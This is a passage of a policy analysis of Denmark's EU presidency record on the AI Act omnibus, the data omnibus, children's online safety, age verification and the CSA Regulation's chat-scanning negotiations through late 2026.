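Denmark had the most success with its requests on timing and relief for small firms. Lawmakers mostly rejected those that would have left authorities or the public with less information, such as the requests on incident reports and registration. They also restored a weaker version of the AI literacy duty for companies and kept the registration duty for systems judged not high-risk, both of which the Commission had proposed removing.

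A match in the table does not prove that Denmark caused the change. The Commission received 513 responses to its call for evidence, and many others had also asked for a delay.

### A ban that Denmark had not requested

During the negotiations, lawmakers added two bans that were in neither the Danish paper nor the Commission's proposal. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It has also banned systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. One target is "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude images.

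The ban prohibits companies from selling AI systems intended to produce such material. They also may not sell a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make it produce such material without significant technical changes, unless it has reasonable safeguards, such as filters, refusal training and ways to report misuse. A person or organisation using a system breaks the ban only if they use it in order to make the material. National law may allow exceptions to the child abuse ban, for example for police work or for testing a system's safeguards.

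A general image generator can therefore stay on the market even if someone occasionally defeats its safeguards, but the supplier must correct misuse that it observes or others report. Authorities and courts will have to decide which safeguards are adequate as the technology changes.

### Critics on both sides

Consumer groups objected to the proposal as soon as it appeared. Agustín Reyna, director general of the European consumer organisation BEUC, called it deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech" (Armangau, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns for financial reform, warned that a biased AI model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. The final law only partly addresses this concern, because the high-risk duties on credit-scoring systems will not apply until December 2027.

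CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but wanted "bolder" changes. It asked the Commission to raise the computing threshold for identifying general-purpose models with systemic risk and to fix the wording on how the Act's copyright provisions apply outside the EU, but lawmakers made neither change.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also finds the final law too timid. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and describes the changes as "more cosmetic than real", saying they mainly gave the EU more time. That is fair for Annex III systems, whose technical requirements hardly changed, but less accurate for machinery, which the Act no longer regulates directly, and for AI literacy, where companies' duty became much lighter.

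### The unfinished data omnibus

Denmark had also hoped for large changes to data protection law. In its October paper, it cited a study estimating that the GDPR and related national rules cost Danish companies nearly €2 billion a year. It suggested setting a minimum level of data processing, below which people would have no right to information about their data or to see the data an organisation holds on them. It also questioned the need for the right to move personal data from one service to another.

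These subjects belonged to the data omnibus, which moved more slowly than the AI omnibus and had no August deadline. Governments did not agree on a position until 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (2026). That was more than seven months after they agreed their mandate on the AI omnibus and almost ten months after the Danish presidency ended. In early December 2026 the data omnibus was still not law, because the Council and the Parliament had yet to adopt a common text.

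## What did Denmark achieve on protecting children online?

Denmark put children first in the telecommunications chapter of its programme. It campaigned for age limits on social media, though the Commission had not yet proposed a law to set them. It also inherited the CSA Regulation, a proposed law against online child sexual abuse, which governments had been arguing over since 2022.

### The Horsens meeting and the Jutland Declaration

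Digital ministers debated age verification for social media and protective measures such as parental controls at an informal meeting in Horsens on 9 and 10 October 2025. According to the Council of the European Union, the vast majority thought voluntary measures were not enough and wanted a legally binding minimum age. Most wanted a single age for the whole EU, partly because it would be easier for platforms to apply, but some wanted each country to set its own. They suggested ages from 14 to 16.

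Stage Olsen gathered signatures there for the Jutland Declaration. The signatories asked for a European law requiring social media companies to verify users' ages effectively while preserving privacy. They also wanted action against addictive design and "dark patterns", interfaces that manipulate people's choices. They invited further reflection on a "digital legal age" but did not name a minimum age (The Brussels Times, *Belgium declines to sign EU declaration on online child protection*). The declaration had no legal force and mainly served to show the Commission how much support a proposal would have.

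Ministers from 25 of the 27 EU member states and two non-members, Norway and Iceland, signed the Danish declaration on better protection of children online. These are the "27 European countries" in the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *European ministers support Danish declaration on better protection of children online* (2025).

Belgium stayed out because its Flemish regional government objected. The federal minister, Vanessa Matz, publicly regretted this. Cieltje Van Achter, the Flemish media minister, called the measures "disproportionate". She did not think people should need a general identification tool, such as the Belgian app Itsme, to use YouTube or Instagram.

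Estonia's ministers thought the declaration made the wrong people responsible. Kristina Kallas, the education minister, said the EU should regulate the large American companies instead of making children responsible for the harm, and predicted that children would soon find ways around a ban. Liisa-Ly Pakosta, the justice and digital minister, wanted authorities to enforce the GDPR's existing limits on using children's data. The Next Web's *Estonia is the rare EU country opposing bans on children’s social media* cites evidence from Australia that supports Kallas's prediction. After the country banned under-16s from major platforms in December 2025, seven in ten children who had held accounts still had active ones.

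### Proving an age without giving a name

Before the debate on age verification, an official from the Danish Agency for Digital Government presented the Danish solution. It lets users prove they are over a given age, such as 15 or 18, without sharing any other personal information. Denmark designed it to work with the Commission's blueprint for age verification and the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a planned app for official documents.

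Such systems separate the organisation that knows a person's identity from the one that needs to know their age. Suppose a 16-year-old wants to open a social media account. She identifies herself to a trusted issuer, for instance with Denmark's national electronic ID. The issuer checks her date of birth and sends her phone a digitally signed statement that she is over 15. Her phone passes this proof to the platform, which checks the signature but does not receive her name or birthday. A well-designed system also prevents the issuer from learning where she used the proof and platforms from using it to link her accounts.

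The Commission's open-source version was first meant to let people prove they are over 18 on sites with adult content, but it could technically support other ages, according to Better Internet for Kids, an EU-backed portal.

This only partly answers Van Achter's objection. The platform would not learn who its users are, but adults would have to prove their age too, since a platform cannot otherwise tell them from children. People without identity documents or a suitable phone could be shut out. A signed proof would stop children from typing a false birth date, one of the tricks Australian children used, but not from borrowing an older relative's account.

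### From a Danish age limit to an EU proposal

On 7 November 2025, the Danish government announced an agreement with a majority of the national parliament to ban social media for children under 15. Some parents could give their children access from 13 after a specific assessment. Stage Olsen said that 94% of Danish children under 13 had a profile on at least one platform, as did more than half of those under 10 (Keaten, 2025, *Denmark to ban social media for anyone under 15 years old*).

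This was national policy, separate from Denmark's work as chair. It still needed legislation and depended on the EU for enforcement. "We cannot force the tech giants to use our app," Stage Olsen said, but she expected the Commission to be able to fine companies that did not verify ages properly. In July 2026, the Commission told France that its planned ban for under-15s conflicted with the Digital Services Act, because only the EU can require platforms to enforce age limits. Tech Policy Press' *Europe wants platforms to prove they are safe for children* listed Denmark among the countries facing the same constraint.

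Meanwhile, EU institutions were considering several age limits. In November 2025, MEPs voted in a non-binding resolution for a minimum age of 16 for social media, or 13 with parental consent (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). In July 2026, a group of experts backed by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for EU-wide limits on social media for under-13s (Schaefer, 2026, *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*). The Commission presented its proposed EU KIDS Act on 17 September.

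| Text | Own account from | Access through parents from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish agreement, November 2025 | 15 | 13 | National political agreement |
| Parliament's resolution, November 2025 | 16 | 13 | Non-binding |
| EU KIDS Act, September 2026 | 15 | 13 | Commission proposal |

The ages in the KIDS Act match those in the Danish agreement, but France and Greece had also chosen 15. Under the Commission's plan, parents could use their own accounts to create "mini accounts" for children aged 13 and 14, with limited contacts and at most an hour of screen time a day. Platforms would have to verify the age of anyone opening a new account and estimate the ages of existing users. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) also describes bans on endless scrolling without stopping points and on notifications during minors'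 sleeping hours. Companies could be fined up to 6% of their global annual sales.

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law, on 11 November 2026. It would ban deceptive and manipulative design by any business with an online interface, extending a rule that now applies only to online platforms. In games aimed at minors, virtual currencies would stay off until a parent approved them. Businesses could not use profiling to target ads at someone they knew "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor, but they would not have to collect extra data to find out. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Commission left age checks to the KIDS Act, and that neither the Parliament nor the Council had yet taken a position on the proposal.

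By early December 2026, proposals covered both of the Jutland Declaration's main requests, but there was no new law on either.

### Detection orders and encrypted messages

The Commission had proposed the CSA Regulation in May 2022. Its most disputed part was the detection order, which would require a company to search its service for child sexual abuse material or for grooming, in which an adult tries to win a child's trust in order to sexually abuse them.

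Known abuse images are the easiest to detect. Software turns each image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images investigators have already identified. New images and grooming have no fingerprint to match, so the software must classify their content, which produces more errors. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If people send 100 million innocent images a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will flag 10,000 of them.

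End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, presents a further problem because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. To obey a detection order, the company would have to put software on its users' phones to check images before encrypting them, a method called client-side scanning. Exempting encrypted services would give abusers an obvious place to go. However, client-side scanning would search the private messages of people not suspected of a crime, and attackers or governments could misuse the software to look for other material. *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025) reports that campaigners, academics and several governments warned of blanket surveillance.

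### How Denmark changed course

According to EDRi's *Chat Control is in the final stretch* (2026), seven countries in a row had failed to broker a common position among governments before Denmark tried. Denmark first tried to keep mandatory detection. The compromise texts it put to national officials in July and September 2025 would have required high-risk services to detect both known and new abuse material. Pingen reports that this included end-to-end encrypted services.

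On 8 October, the presidency asked the member states' ambassadors to prepare an agreement for a Council meeting on 14 October, but too few governments supported the text. The German government was among those concerned about mandatory orders, particularly for encrypted services. Its position mattered because Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's population.

Denmark gave up on mandatory detection on 30 October. In its note to ambassadors, published as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the presidency wrote that the chances of a compromise including it within a reasonable time "seem to be exhausted". It attributed the opposition to concerns about users' fundamental rights, cybersecurity and the accuracy of the technology. It proposed deleting the five articles on detection orders and keeping most of the rest.

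EU privacy law generally forbids companies from scanning private messages, but a temporary exception from 2021 allowed them to look for child sexual abuse voluntarily. That exception was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and Denmark also proposed making it permanent to avoid a legal gap.

Spain and France, which wanted a tougher law, were disappointed with the new approach when ambassadors discussed it on 5 November. One diplomat said it removed "most of the added value" of the Commission's proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Online child abuse content*. Governments nevertheless agreed on a negotiating mandate on 26 November, and trilogues began on 9 December, while Denmark still held the presidency.

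The mandate would still require companies to assess how abusers might use their services and take proportionate steps to prevent it. Services would fall into three risk categories, and providers of those in the highest might have to help develop protective technology. National authorities could order companies to remove or block illegal material, and a new EU Centre would maintain a database of verified abuse material and pass reports to the police. The Commission would have to assess, within three years of the law's entry into force, whether to add detection obligations.

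### Objections from both sides

The Netherlands welcomed the end of mandatory detection but refused to support the mandate. Its government objected that a permanent exception would end the regular reassessment of whether voluntary scanning justified the loss of privacy and security. The criticism was fair because Denmark's proposed review would consider adding detection obligations, not whether voluntary scanning should continue.

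In a statement in the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026), Italy objected to letting private companies, most of them from outside Europe, scan messages on a mass scale "without proper counterweights". It wanted a national authority to check whether each company's scanning was proportionate. It also wanted companies to search only for known material or, at most, new material that had turned up in ordinary investigations. Italy said this was in line with the advice of the EU's privacy watchdogs, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

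Child-protection groups regretted the loss of mandatory detection. Eurochild, a network of children's rights organisations, welcomed the permanent basis for voluntary scanning and the duty to assess risks, but worried about "limited enforceability". ECLAG, a coalition that includes Eurochild, wanted companies to be required to detect and block at least known abuse material. Hungary's government also complained that the mandate contained no effective response to the growth in abuse, but accepted it as a first step.

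Each side had identified a real weakness in the Danish compromise. It would let companies scan unencrypted messages without suspecting anyone, and it would not impose detection orders on companies that chose not to scan.

### Negotiations after the presidency

Denmark failed to prevent the legal gap. The permanent exception was part of a regulation that was still far from adoption, so on 19 December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the temporary one until April 2028. The Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228 on 26 March 2026, and the exception lapsed a week later.

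Governments adopted a renewed exception on 23 July, again until 2028. It does not cover end-to-end encrypted services, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). MEPs had voted 322 to 255 for an amendment limiting scans to suspects identified by the courts, but it failed because it needed an absolute majority. The campaigner Patrick Breyer, quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, dismissed the exemption for encrypted messages as symbolic because, he said, companies do not scan those anyway.

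Encryption was now one of the easier subjects in the talks on the permanent law. The Cypriot presidency expected agreement on it because both the Council and the Parliament excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from detection, according to an April paper from the Council of the EU (2026). The main dispute was about unencrypted private messages. In June, Meister (2026) reported in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that the Council wanted companies to be free to scan these messages voluntarily, while the Parliament wanted mandatory orders aimed as narrowly as possible. The Council opposed these orders after failing for three years to agree on mandatory detection.

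In the sixth political trilogue on 29 September, negotiators agreed on tasks for the EU Centre but not on private messages, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. Ireland, which by then held the Council presidency, had offered a compromise in which companies would need "search plans", apparently descriptions of their scanning technology and safeguards. German officials opposed the idea beforehand because they did not understand it. The Council also feared that scanning only individual suspects would uncover less abuse material than companies were already finding.

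When Rudl wrote, negotiators had not set a date for another political round, but experts were due to continue work on private messages in October. In early December 2026, the CSA Regulation was still not law, and companies were scanning under the temporary exception.

### New duties alongside fewer duties

Stage Olsen called for a moratorium on new digital rules in June 2025, but by October she was leading 25 EU governments in a request for new rules. Four days after the Horsens meeting, her government asked the Commission to delay or remove duties in the AI Act.

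Taken literally, the moratorium and the Jutland Declaration contradict each other. Stage Olsen's later remarks suggest a way to reconcile her aims. She told Keaten that the technology giants had "an absurd amount of money" but would not invest in children's safety, whereas much of Denmark's case against the AI Act concerned the costs to small firms. A government can reasonably ask more of the largest companies and less of small ones. But several of Denmark's requests on the AI Act, including those on registration and on reporting breaches of fundamental rights, would have helped companies of any size.

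Another defence is that simplification can mean fewer different rules, even if some are stricter. A single European age limit would be easier for platforms to apply than 27 national ones. The Commission used similar reasoning for the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace 27 national versions of existing consumer rules while adding nearly 20 obligations. This defence works for age verification but does not justify deleting the AI Act duties that Denmark wanted to remove, since those were already uniform across the EU.

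The two policies also overlapped, because the high-risk duties Denmark wanted to postpone include considering whether a system could harm minors.

Denmark had argued that companies should not have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules before technical standards were ready. Mitchell Rutledge of the lobby group CCIA Europe made a similar complaint about the KIDS Act, telling Smalley that the Commission had left the technical and security standards for age verification to later rules. Platforms would have more to work with than makers of high-risk AI did in 2025, because the Commission has already unveiled an age verification app. Still, if late standards justify delay for AI companies, they should count in favour of delay for social media companies too.

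Digital rights campaigners had nearly the opposite priorities to Denmark's. EDRi wanted the AI Act to apply on time and opposed compulsory age checks. Its policy adviser Simeon de Brouwer told Smalley that the EU should "make platforms prove that they are safe" instead of making everyone prove their age. Denmark wanted social media rules to do both, and the Jutland Declaration covered addictive design as well as age checks. For high-risk AI, however, Denmark was prepared to give companies at least another year before they had to prove that their systems were safe.
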